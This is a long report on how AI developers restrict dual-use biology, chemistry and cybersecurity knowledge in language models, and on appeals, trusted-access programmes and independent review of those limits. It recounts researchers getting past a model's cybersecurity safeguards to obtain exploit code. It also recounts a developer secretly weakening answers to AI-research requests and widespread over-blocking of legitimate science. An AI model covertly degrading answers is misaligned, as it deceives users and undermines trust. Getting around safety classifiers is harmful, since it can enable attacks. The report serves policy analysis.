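# Independent oversight boards and appeals for AI developers' restrictions on scientific knowledge

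## How AI developers restrict scientific knowledge, and who sets the criteria

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, much of it scientific. Some of this science could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore impose knowledge restrictions, which are limits on the information their models contain or will provide. Most restrictions apply to biology, chemistry and computer security, where much of the research is dual-use, meaning that it is legitimate but its results or methods could also be used to cause serious harm.

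A developer that wants to restrict dangerous knowledge must first decide which knowledge is dangerous, and the rules it uses to decide are its hazard criteria. Some criteria are written down, while others exist only as examples that a model has learned a pattern from. The developer's own staff write them, sometimes after consulting outside experts, and the developer chooses how much to publish. The method of restriction largely determines how much a scientist can find out about the criteria and how quickly the developer can correct a mistake.

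On 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has heavy restrictions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is open only to a small group of approved organisations.

### Five methods

Data filtering is the earliest restriction, applied before or during training. The developer removes documents on a chosen subject so that the model never learns from them. The collections are too large for people to read, so an automated filter selects the documents using criteria that the developer sets. Developers publish little about these criteria. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied Fable 5, describes the company's practice as "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification".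 Readers cannot tell from this description whether the company removes hazardous virology or only material such as spam.

Mistakes in filtering training data are the slowest to correct, because the developer has to train the model further on the missing material or include it in the next model, which takes months more often than weeks. Someone also has to notice the gap, and a model that never learned a subject will answer badly without refusing or warning the user.

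Unlearning aims at the same result after a model has been trained. Engineers adjust the model until it performs poorly on a chosen subject, while trying to preserve its other abilities. The developer again picks the subject, usually by assembling texts or test questions that represent it. Unlearning can also damage knowledge of related subjects, because a model does not store virology and immunology separately. The effect is often shallow, and a fairly small amount of further training can restore the lost knowledge. A developer can therefore reverse unlearning more easily than filtering, though it still has to train and test a new version. Anthropic's launch announcement does not list unlearning among Fable 5's safeguards.

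Neither method explains why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in biology, because the two models have the same weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Anthropic restricts Fable 5, the public version, by other means.

One of those means is the trained refusal. Late in training, the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests or to answer them only in safe terms. OpenAI has long trained its models to refuse dangerous requests, and its descriptions of its biology safeguards omit details that could help people get around them. Developers normally publish their criteria only as a usage policy, which lists forbidden purposes in broad terms. The training examples, which determine what the model actually refuses, generally stay inside the company. Correcting a trained refusal takes more training, which a developer may postpone until its next release. When tests of Fable 5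 found weak responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm, for instance, Anthropic changed the standing instructions in its chat application and left the more thorough fix to future models.

Most of what biologists noticed in Fable 5 came from a different mechanism, the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and triggers a block when it flags one as risky. After a block in Fable 5, a less capable fallback model normally answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. The fallback was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and later Claude Opus 5 for biology. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a consultancy's guide that draws on Anthropic's help pages, adds that the classifiers also scan connected files, search results and the model's memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

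The hazard criteria for the biology classifier are set out in what Anthropic calls a constitution, which is a set of rules that separate allowed content from restricted content. Staff write the rules, build training data from them, train the classifier on that data and check what it catches. This process does not change the main model, so the company can repeat it within weeks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the procedure and names some of the restricted fields, but does not reproduce any of the rules.

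Developers can change how they handle flagged requests even faster. Fable 5 launched with a further restriction on requests about building frontier AI models. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the original system card, which stated that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". By 11 June Anthropic had replaced them with an ordinary, visible fallback. Although this restriction did not concern biology, it shows that users learn of a block only when the developer chooses to announce it.

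Trusted access, the fifth method, focuses on the person making a request rather than the request itself. The developer vets applicants and gives those it approves a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. This can be the quickest remedy for an individual scientist because approval requires no retraining. However, the criteria stay the same for everyone else, and approval cannot restore knowledge that data filtering kept out of the model.

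### Launch and withdrawal

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, and it acknowledged at the time that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. It said they affected fewer than 5% of sessions overall. That average covers every user and subject, so it is a poor guide to how often biologists were affected. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the over-blocking became a running joke, and some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

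Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended the model for a reason unrelated to biology. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

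The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that much weaker ones could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

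Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, placed the order in a history of controls that have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. But the order changed Anthropic's restrictions quickly, with a stricter classifier ready less than three weeks after an outside authority objected. All of the pressure was for more blocking, and no body with comparable power was pressing Anthropic on behalf of the people whose harmless requests it refused.

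### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Anthropic's case starts from the model's chemical and biological capabilities, which the company divides into two levels: CB-1 concerns making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns making novel ones. It treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but conceded that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It concluded that without safeguards, the model could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift, meaning help they could not have found elsewhere.

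The old, narrow block had come to look inadequate for two reasons. Anthropic had grown more concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with high-risk biological research, and its models had become better at practical scientific tasks. In one test drawn from gene therapy, Mythos-class models predicted the effects of genetic changes on a viral carrier better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task. The company considered the result promising for medicine but also worrying, because similar skills could help someone design a dangerous virus.

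Good and bad requests can also look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril was developed from research on toxic components of snake venom. An attacker who knows this can present a dangerous task as routine research. Anthropic cited the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, in which the agencies judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

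Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with a crude classifier because a precise one takes many rounds of tuning, and waiting for it would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It accepted many false positives, which are blocked requests that the criteria are not meant to catch. It reasoned that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, whereas a wrongly blocked question is frustrating. Anthropic also said of its cybersecurity classifiers that a wide safety margin helps because a user who tricks the system in a minor way usually reaches only the low-risk requests inside the margin.

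The claim about uplift is empirical, so outsiders with enough access can check it. IntuitionLabs reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received an unredacted version of Anthropic's risk assessment along with 110 pages of further material. The decision to release early with a crude filter gave programmers and lawyers a better model in June, while biologists bore much of the burden. Anthropic may have balanced these interests well, but no test of the model's capabilities can settle whether it did. Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, accused the company of "ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering".

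### The August rewrite

Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on the changes, but did not name them or describe their advice in its announcement. It then retrained the classifier and checked that harmful and dual-use research content would still generally trigger it. Anthropic released the update on 7 August, 59 days after the launch.

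Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own testing. Fable 5 would now answer far more questions about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology, and help doctors and nurses more with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic said the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

In August Anthropic presented the 85% as a cut in biology-related fallbacks across its products. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the same number to blocks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower claim. Neither version measures how researchers fared. The gains also varied by product. IntuitionLabs quotes Anthropic figures showing that fallbacks of all kinds dropped by roughly 67% in the Claude.ai chat application but by only 7% on the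 Claude Platform, which developers use to build their own tools. Some of that gap probably comes from the mix of subjects, since people writing software will run into the cybersecurity classifier more often.

Anthropic's diagram of the classifier runs from clearly benign content, through a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign, to dual-use content and finally clearly harmful content. For any system of review, it matters more that the update shrank the blocked part of the margin but left dual-use content blocked. The classifier is doing what its constitution requires when a virologist's dual-use question goes to Opus 5, so this is not a false positive in Anthropic's sense. Retraining the classifier to be more accurate will not help the virologist, who needs either different criteria or a place in a trusted access programme.

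### Later Claude models, and OpenAI

Anthropic has kept that line through two further releases. When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, the company kept the previous generation's biology safeguards, although its tests still placed the stronger model below the next risk tier. It also continued to route requests about life sciences research and development to Opus models. Anthropic did loosen its cybersecurity restrictions. Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards had blocked, but may not write exploits for them. For biology, the company offered an access programme, developed with the US government, instead of loosening its public rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, describes the same division, with strong biology safeguards on Fable and an application process for biomedical organisations that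 want Mythos.

The restriction now has little effect across science as a whole and falls mainly on particular fields. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger the safeguards.

The criteria also depend on comparisons between models, which go out of date. Opus 5 answers biology questions without any fallback because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that area, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 82.6% on a protein design test with its safeguards off, compared with 79.1% for the earlier Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. One benchmark is weak evidence, but it suggests that restrictions based on which model is most capable will need revising every few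 months.

OpenAI uses a similar mixture of methods. It describes several layers of safeguards for GPT-5.6, including automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. It reserves the most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted users. As with Fable 5, the model itself contains the restricted knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests for which OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block hazardous biology queries, and the model was highly capable on every biology benchmark SecureBio tried.

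OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with further training for biology and drug discovery, available only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners. For the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports safer handling of harmful requests and fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless ones than in GPT-5.6 Sol. This claim covers difficult requests in general, so a virologist could not tell from it which questions the newer model will answer.

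## What a scientist can do today when a model refuses

A virologist whose question goes to a weaker model can reword it, try another company's model or manage without. Getting the developer to change its decision is harder. A user can appeal against an account ban, apply for trusted access or report a block as a mistake. In the European Union, a law on online services also lets users complain about certain decisions. Researchers have also protested in public, and a protest in June 2026 led to a change within about a day.

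### Appeals against account bans

Anthropic's appeals procedure deals with accounts, and its instructions give no way to contest a single blocked answer. The company may ban a user for repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaking its terms of service or opening an account in a country it does not serve. To appeal, the user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form, which Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews. Users can contest a warning by email, and members of an organisation that the company has paused over unusual activity can request a review. The company warns that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch.

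Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. That is about one appeal for every 29 bans. About 10.6% of the appeals succeeded, so the company reversed roughly one ban in 270. These rates are approximate because some appeals may concern bans from before January.

One in ten appeals succeeds, so reviewers do overturn some decisions. But that rate is a poor guide to how many of the other 11 million bans were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Spammers have little reason to appeal, but so do innocent users who can quickly switch to a competitor.

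The figures cover bans for every reason, and Anthropic does not break them down, so outsiders cannot tell how many involved scientific work. Scientists do sometimes lose access. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that this happened to researchers whose work the company believed could have supported biological weapons development. But a ban appeal does not help a scientist whose question only triggers a fallback, because that scientist still has an account.

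### Trusted access

Anthropic's main answer to biologists is trusted access, which took some time to arrive. In August, *Expanding support for scientists* invited researchers in any field to apply for up to $50,000 in usage credits per project, but biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus-class models while the company set up an access programme for them.

That programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, offers approved users Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. In early September, only selected American organisations could join, by invitation, according to R&D World. Since the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic has invited life scientists to apply, although it still describes those with access as vetted organisations. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which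 may worry a lab with unpublished results.

OpenAI runs separate programmes for its general models and its specialised biology models. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the general models and is open only to organisations. The applicant must prove their identity and their authority to act for the institution, and the research must fit the institution's mission. In the programme's terms, OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees access. The institution must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover third-party claims against OpenAI that arise from use in breach of the terms. A large university can probably meet these conditions with its existing policies, but a start-up or small institute may struggle to meet them even if its science is good.

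The specialised models belong to the GPT-Rosalind family. OpenAI at first limited them to business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), then opened access to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. It judges applicants on the public benefit of their research, the quality of their governance and the security of their systems.

GPT-Rosalind has two levels of access. The lower one, Discovery, covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. The higher one, Research, is for frontier work, and a Discovery customer must pass a further review to get it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an academic lab in the United States can apply through a special plan, and the head of the lab submits the application. A university lab anywhere else can get access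 only if its institution has an Enterprise or Business agreement. Approval of one lab does not extend to the rest of its university.

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The program allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects while still blocking help with weapons. It is for selected institutions that already have service agreements. They request an application form from their account representative, so a scientist whose employer is not a customer has no one to request it from.

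Security researchers can get access more easily. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work" and announced three tiers of access for professionals. The lowest, Defense Access, accepts individuals, including independent researchers and people who look for software flaws for rewards. These applicants show government ID and describe their work. Red Team Access is for teams that attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Specialized Access is for people who test critical systems such as power grids.

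The two higher tiers accept only organisations and require quite specific evidence. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither can submit a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, proof that two of its testers hold certifications, and a recent report or client reference. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval, but applicants can see what evidence the company wants. OpenAI's conditions for biology are much broader, perhaps because biology has no equivalent of a certified penetration tester.

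The published terms of these programmes differ most in how quickly applicants get an answer and what they can do about a refusal.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Organisations | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement, and labs at US universities |
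| Target for a decision | Two days for Defense Access, two weeks for Red Team Access, none for Specialized Access | None stated | None stated |
| Reasons for a refusal | No commitment to give them | No commitment to give them | A decision notice, with no commitment to give reasons |
| After a refusal | Reapply after seven days | No procedure stated | Follow the notice, then contact OpenAI Support |

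Red Team reviews currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier receive it while they wait, so a delay may not stop all their work.

Anthropic recommends reapplying when something has changed or when the applicant has stronger evidence. This helps a firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but not an applicant who has no new evidence and thinks the requirement itself is unreasonable. The application for Specialized Access comes closer to allowing that objection, because the organisation must explain which legitimate activities it cannot carry out under Red Team Access. However, a successful applicant wins an exception only for itself, and the rules for the lower tier do not change.

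Both companies reserve "sole discretion" over customers they have already admitted. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access to its cyber programme whenever it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's biology terms are broader and let the company take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or its business, including adding new conditions or ending access without a refund. Developers have good reason to want this power, since an approved account in the wrong hands could do great damage in a day. But neither programme's terms provide for a review afterwards, and a lab that has planned a year's work around a model has no assurance of keeping access.

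### Reporting a mistaken block

For a single refusal, the closest thing to an appeal is a form for members of Anthropic's cyber programme. Anthropic (2026) described the process in a September email to one member. The member first checks that the request came from the approved organisation and that the task falls within the dual-use work the approval covers. If so, the block may be a false positive, and the member can submit the details through the form. Anthropic promised that its team would review "the specific block" and said that such reports help it refine the safeguards. Some work, such as developing ransomware, stays blocked for every member.

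That email predates the three tiers. Anthropic now tells members who are still blocked to check the account settings with an administrator, then confirm that their work falls within their tier. It also warns members to expect some blocks on permitted work while it is still adjusting the classifiers.

Biologists outside a trusted access programme have less recourse. Anthropic ended its August announcement by inviting users to keep sharing feedback, but it did not promise to review individual blocks. Many reports together can still help, because the staff who train a classifier need examples of harmless requests that trigger it, and working scientists often come across these. A report about a dual-use question is less likely to succeed, because the classifier is meant to block such questions.

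Scientists may also be unable to send the evidence that would support their case. OpenAI asks GPT-Rosalind customers who contact support to include the exact error and when it occurred, but tells them not to put sensitive research data in an ordinary message. This is sensible security advice, but it can make it harder for a lab to dispute a block, because the details that would show a request is legitimate are often ones it must keep confidential.

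### Complaints under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates companies that store or publish material supplied by their users. These companies must give reasons when they remove a user's content or suspend an account for breaking their rules. Online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, must also run a free complaints system unless they are among the smallest, and they may not let software alone decide complaints. Users who are still dissatisfied can turn to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

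Whether these rights apply to an AI chatbot depends on the feature being used. Anthropic publishes a report under the Act for "certain features of Claude.ai", most recently for May to December 2025, which covers how it handles complaints. The company's Transparency Hub, which links to the report, does not name the features. Given the Act's definition of a platform, they are most likely tools for publishing or sharing material made with Claude, rather than private conversations.

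This law is poorly suited to fallbacks, because its right to complain concerns what a company does to a user's content or account. When Anthropic reroutes a question from Fable 5 to Opus 5, it removes nothing the user posted and leaves the account unchanged. A biologist in France might be able to use the Act to challenge a suspension or the removal of a document they had shared through Claude, but probably not to get an answer about virology from the stronger model.

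### Public protest

The fastest change happened outside any formal procedure, when Anthropic walked back Fable 5's hidden limits on AI-research requests. It had disclosed the limits in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. Goldman explained in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the model still answered these requests, but Anthropic had deliberately weakened the answers. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

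Researchers began objecting on social media within hours of the launch. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hampering others who tried to do the same. When the restricted subject is AI research, the company writing the hazard criteria competes with the people it restricts, a problem that mostly doesn't arise in biology.

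About a day after the launch, Anthropic told Goldman it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company kept the restriction and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, one of the critics, thought the reversal had dealt with the simplest part of the problem. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he wrote that he could now at least test the model on his own work and know whether it was restricting him. The secrecy had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have. He also wanted a programme giving academics and researchers at non-profits access without the safeguards. He argued that science advances when many independent people test one another's ideas, so a few companies with the best models cannot do it alone.

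This protest was unusually effective, partly because the critics had large audiences and included AI safety experts who normally side with Anthropic. The remedy was also easy, because Fable 5 already had a visible fallback for biology and computer security that Anthropic could extend to a third subject. Biologists who complained about excessive blocking, by contrast, were asking for a better classifier, which took until August. The critics also knew about the hidden limits only because Anthropic had published them. If a developer didn't disclose such limits, nobody would protest until someone noticed the weaker answers.

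Complaints from individual scientists are harder to weigh. A commenter on Lambert's post who works on genomic language models (AI systems trained on DNA sequences) wrote, "I won't even try to talk to Fable". The comments also include a complaint about a blocked question on a little-known 2012 paper in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the limits on AI research would hold back people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. These personal accounts and opinions may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them against the company's records or tell how common such experiences are.

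The genomics researcher's comment does point to a problem that Anthropic's statistics would not show. A scientist who expects a refusal and never asks the question triggers no fallback and files no report. If many biologists stopped asking, the classifier would block fewer requests and appear to be improving.

### Independence, reasons and the criteria themselves

The developer's own staff decide nearly every formal request. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team designs the systems that detect violations and also hears appeals against bans, and its name is on the email about false positives. These employees know what a classifier is supposed to catch and can correct it quickly. But they are judging their own work, and their employer would take much of the blame for a biological attack while losing little when a virologist gets a weaker answer.

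Outsiders have a small part in the process. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, which also helped it develop the life sciences programme. The government provides a second opinion on security, but a refused applicant cannot appeal to it. The dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act are independent of the developer, but they are unlikely to hear a case about a fallback.

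Scientists also get little explanation. The fallback notice in Fable 5 does not identify the rule that applied. Applicants for trusted access receive a decision, but neither company commits to explaining a refusal. A rejected lab may therefore be unable to tell whether it failed because of its security controls, which it could fix before reapplying, or because of its research topic, in which case reapplying would waste its time. The Digital Services Act imposes a duty to give reasons, but only for decisions about content and accounts.

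Challenging the hazard criteria is harder still. Ban reviewers consider whether the user broke the policy, error report reviewers consider whether the classifier misread the request, and trusted access staff consider whether the applicant is trustworthy. A toxicologist might believe that a whole class of blocked questions is harmless because the answers are in standard textbooks. The toxicologist has broken no policy and the classifier has read the questions correctly, so neither review would address this objection. Trusted access would at best exempt one lab from the rule.

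When Anthropic revised its biology criteria in August, it chose which experts to consult and which of their suggestions to accept. A toxicologist it did not consult cannot identify the rule that needs changing, because the rule is unpublished.

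## What independent review would mean, and the case for and against it

An independent body could help that toxicologist only if it could read the rule and press the developer to change it, not just hear complaints about individual refusals. "Oversight" can mean at least five different jobs, and a body that does one well may be useless for the others.

### Five functions

In a review, someone examines a decision they did not make. An appeal is a review that the person affected has a right to start. Developers' hazard criteria allow for both, and for auditing and advice, which do not begin with a complaint.

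| Function | Question | Who starts it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria review | Is this rule justified? | The reviewing body, on a schedule or before a rule takes effect | A changed or deleted rule |
| Individual appeal | Did the developer treat this person correctly under its rules? | The user | An answer, an account or access for that user |
| Field challenge | Is the rule wrong for a whole discipline? | Scientists acting together | A ruling on the rule, with reasons |
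| Audit | Does the system block what the criteria say it should? | The auditor | An error rate and a list of discrepancies |
| Advice | What should the developer do? | Usually the developer | An opinion the developer may ignore |

Criteria review and field challenges both concern the rules themselves, but they differ in who chooses the subjects. A criteria review body chooses its own and may never consider toxicology, whereas field challenges give toxicologists a right to be heard, so they can insist on it. An auditor takes the rules as given, so a classifier that applies a bad rule perfectly will pass the audit.

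### Four cases

A student who asked Fable 5 a basic biology question in June 2026 would probably have received an answer from Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead. An appeal would have helped the student little, because Opus 4.8 replies within seconds and no panel could have met before the homework was due.

An audit suits this case better. That June, seconds0 published a small one on a personal web page, using 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The results show that the classifier was blocking textbook material, though 15 questions per subject are too few to establish that it blocked high-school biology at a higher rate than virology.

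Anthropic had already admitted the fault, so an auditor could only have quantified it. Whether the company was right to accept the fault until August depends on how wide the safety margin should be, which is a question for criteria review.

Suppose that a developer rejects a virologist's application for trusted access. An individual appeal makes sense here because the dispute concerns one application and a good deal is at stake. A reviewer could check whether staff overlooked evidence or treated a similar lab differently. The reviewer could then tell the developer to decide again and give reasons, instead of granting access directly. At present, developers make the final decision. Anthropic, for example, calls its judging decisions "final and binding" in the rules for its research credits programme, which include a biosecurity assessment of each application.

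Even a good appeals panel will dismiss this virologist's appeal if the virologist's institute has no service agreement with OpenAI and the panel can only apply the company's rules for special access. The virologist's objection is that a commercial contract is a poor test of who can be trusted with dual-use research. To consider that objection, a panel would need authority over the access rules as well as the hazard criteria.

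If a learned society objects to the blocking of toxicology, every refusal its members receive may be correct under the rule, so the society would need to bring a field challenge against the rule itself. The review body would first have to grant the society standing, the right to bring a challenge. It could then hear evidence that members have abandoned work or that the blocked answers are already in textbooks.

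The society would have to prepare its case without knowing much about the rule. Anthropic's help pages list classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development and distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. The society could learn from this list roughly which topics are restricted, but not where each restriction ends. Anthropic could also invite the society to advise on its next rewrite, as it consulted other experts in August, but the society would have nowhere to appeal if Anthropic rejected its advice.

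Users could not have appealed against Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research, because they could not tell when it applied. Outside testers might also have struggled to detect it. Anthropic estimated that it affected 0.03% of traffic, so a random sample of 10,000 requests would have contained about three affected ones. Testers who suspected a limit could have sent AI-research questions, but they would still have had to distinguish a deliberately poor answer from an ordinary mistake.

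The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its decisions on users' posts, did such testing for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It bought ordinary commercial access to ten models from six companies and collected 13,524 responses. When it asked for flyers and satirical poems criticising governments or leaders, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about countries with restrictive laws. The board needed no developer's permission to find this pattern, but it could not tell whether the cause was company policy, training data or something else.

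Some refusals cited a general rule against criticising world leaders, but the same models then produced the same flyer about Donald Trump. A scientist should therefore be wary of basing an appeal on a model's stated reason for refusing. The board also switched off the cloud providers' extra content filters, which made sense for studying the underlying models. But an audit of knowledge restrictions would have to keep the developer's classifiers on, because they do much of the blocking.

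A reviewer with a right to read the criteria could have found the hidden limit before launch and considered the decision to restrict AI research separately from the decision to conceal the restriction. According to Goldman, Anthropic argued that enforcing the restriction through its safeguards avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. This may be a good reason to restrict the work, but Anthropic soon found that it could restrict it openly.

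### Whether wrong refusals do real damage

The case for independent review depends on four claims: that wrong refusals do real damage, that the developer bears little of it and has interests of its own, that outsiders can judge more fairly, and that review need not leak hazardous information or cause dangerous delay. If any of these claims is false, the case is much weaker.

There is less evidence that the restrictions damage research than the complaints suggest. A blocked scientist can usually switch to a weaker model or a competitor's, and the published anecdotes are not enough to estimate how much research has been lost.

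In a guest post published by Cremieux, an anonymous biologist and fierce critic of Anthropic argues that slow experiments on living systems hold biology back more than a shortage of intelligence does. If so, losing access to a smarter model harms biology less than it might seem, which is another reason for doubt. The biologist would probably disagree, since the same post predicts that advanced models could save millions of lives.

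The best reply draws on Anthropic's own case for its safeguards, which is that a model could significantly help attackers. Such a model should also be valuable to a vaccine lab, and Anthropic agrees that AI has the most to offer in biology and medicine. Anthropic therefore cannot easily argue that researchers lose little from the safeguards, though it can argue that the loss is worth bearing.

### Whether developers have the wrong incentives

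The main argument for leaving the matter to competition is that a company loses money when it turns away good customers. Drug companies can pay well for a useful model, and a developer that refuses them risks losing their business to a rival. Anthropic's August rewrite fits this view, because no outside body had ordered it. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, had called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

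But the August rewrite mainly helped with health and schoolwork, which many people ask about. Virologists are a much smaller market, and their dual-use questions stayed blocked. Switching to a competitor helps them only if it sets different limits, and OpenAI also reserves its most sensitive biology for approved users. Competition is an even weaker remedy for restrictions on AI research, because the customers a developer blocks may be its competitors.

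But a developer's interests can also favour looser restrictions. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warn that commercial pressure can tempt companies to cut corners on safety. They cite Google's announcement, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. A reviewer who heard only from refused scientists would hear only the case for loosening restrictions. If a developer's interests make its judgement unreliable, an independent body must also be free to find a rule too lax.

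### Whether outsiders would judge better

Developers can reasonably say that they know the threat best, because they see attempts at misuse in their own traffic, test models before release and may receive warnings from governments. In the podcast discussion *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said that deciding whether an abusive post should stay online is often easy, but that few people have the knowledge, time and resources to judge a major decision about AI.

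But a developer that knows its model well may still get the science wrong. The anonymous biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a set of bioinformatics problems that Anthropic had released, and reported finding several errors in about an hour. One problem asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes came from a mouse. In another, the genetic data from a supposedly contaminated sample matched a different organism from the one in the answer key. The biologist had not checked every problem and conceded that some of the criticisms might be wrong.

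BioMysteryBench measures research skill, so its flaws are only indirect evidence about Anthropic's tests for biological hazards. The biologist could not inspect those tests, which is a stronger argument for independent review than the benchmark's flaws are. Anthropic may have done the work well, but a scientist outside the company has to trust that it did.

Much would depend on the standard of review, meaning how closely the body examines a decision. A panel could accept the developer's evidence about what attackers attempt and what the model can do, then decide for itself whether a blocked answer adds anything to a standard textbook. A panel with a toxicologist would likely know more about that second question than the developer's security staff, but a panel made up entirely of lawyers would not.

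Outsiders are also less independent if the developer can choose among them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, but promised another organisation "wide-ranging access". Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a company with that choice can avoid an examiner it expects to be difficult.

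### Leaks and delay

A panel that explains why one answer is dangerous and a similar one is harmless may show an attacker what separates the two. It could also slow down an urgent response. A developer that discovers a new way past its safeguards cannot wait for the panel before blocking it.

Delay is the easier problem to solve, because the developer can block first and the panel can review the decision later. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI research projects. A team can appeal an auditor's findings, but any constraints stay in force during the appeal unless the team has fixed the problem. The review board may order a new audit, although the paper encourages it to rely mainly on the original meeting so the team does not gain extra time to prepare.

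If this arrangement were applied to hazard criteria, the scientist would bear the delay. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, so a panel that took three months to review one refusal could easily rule on a model the company had already replaced. A ruling on the criteria would stay useful longer, because Anthropic has carried its biology safeguards over from one model to the next.

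Leaks are harder to prevent without weakening the review. Panel members can sign confidentiality agreements, and developers can evidently share sensitive material with outsiders, since Anthropic gave SecureBio an unredacted risk assessment. But if the panel's reasons also stay secret, other scientists cannot check them or use them in a later challenge.

### Legislation instead

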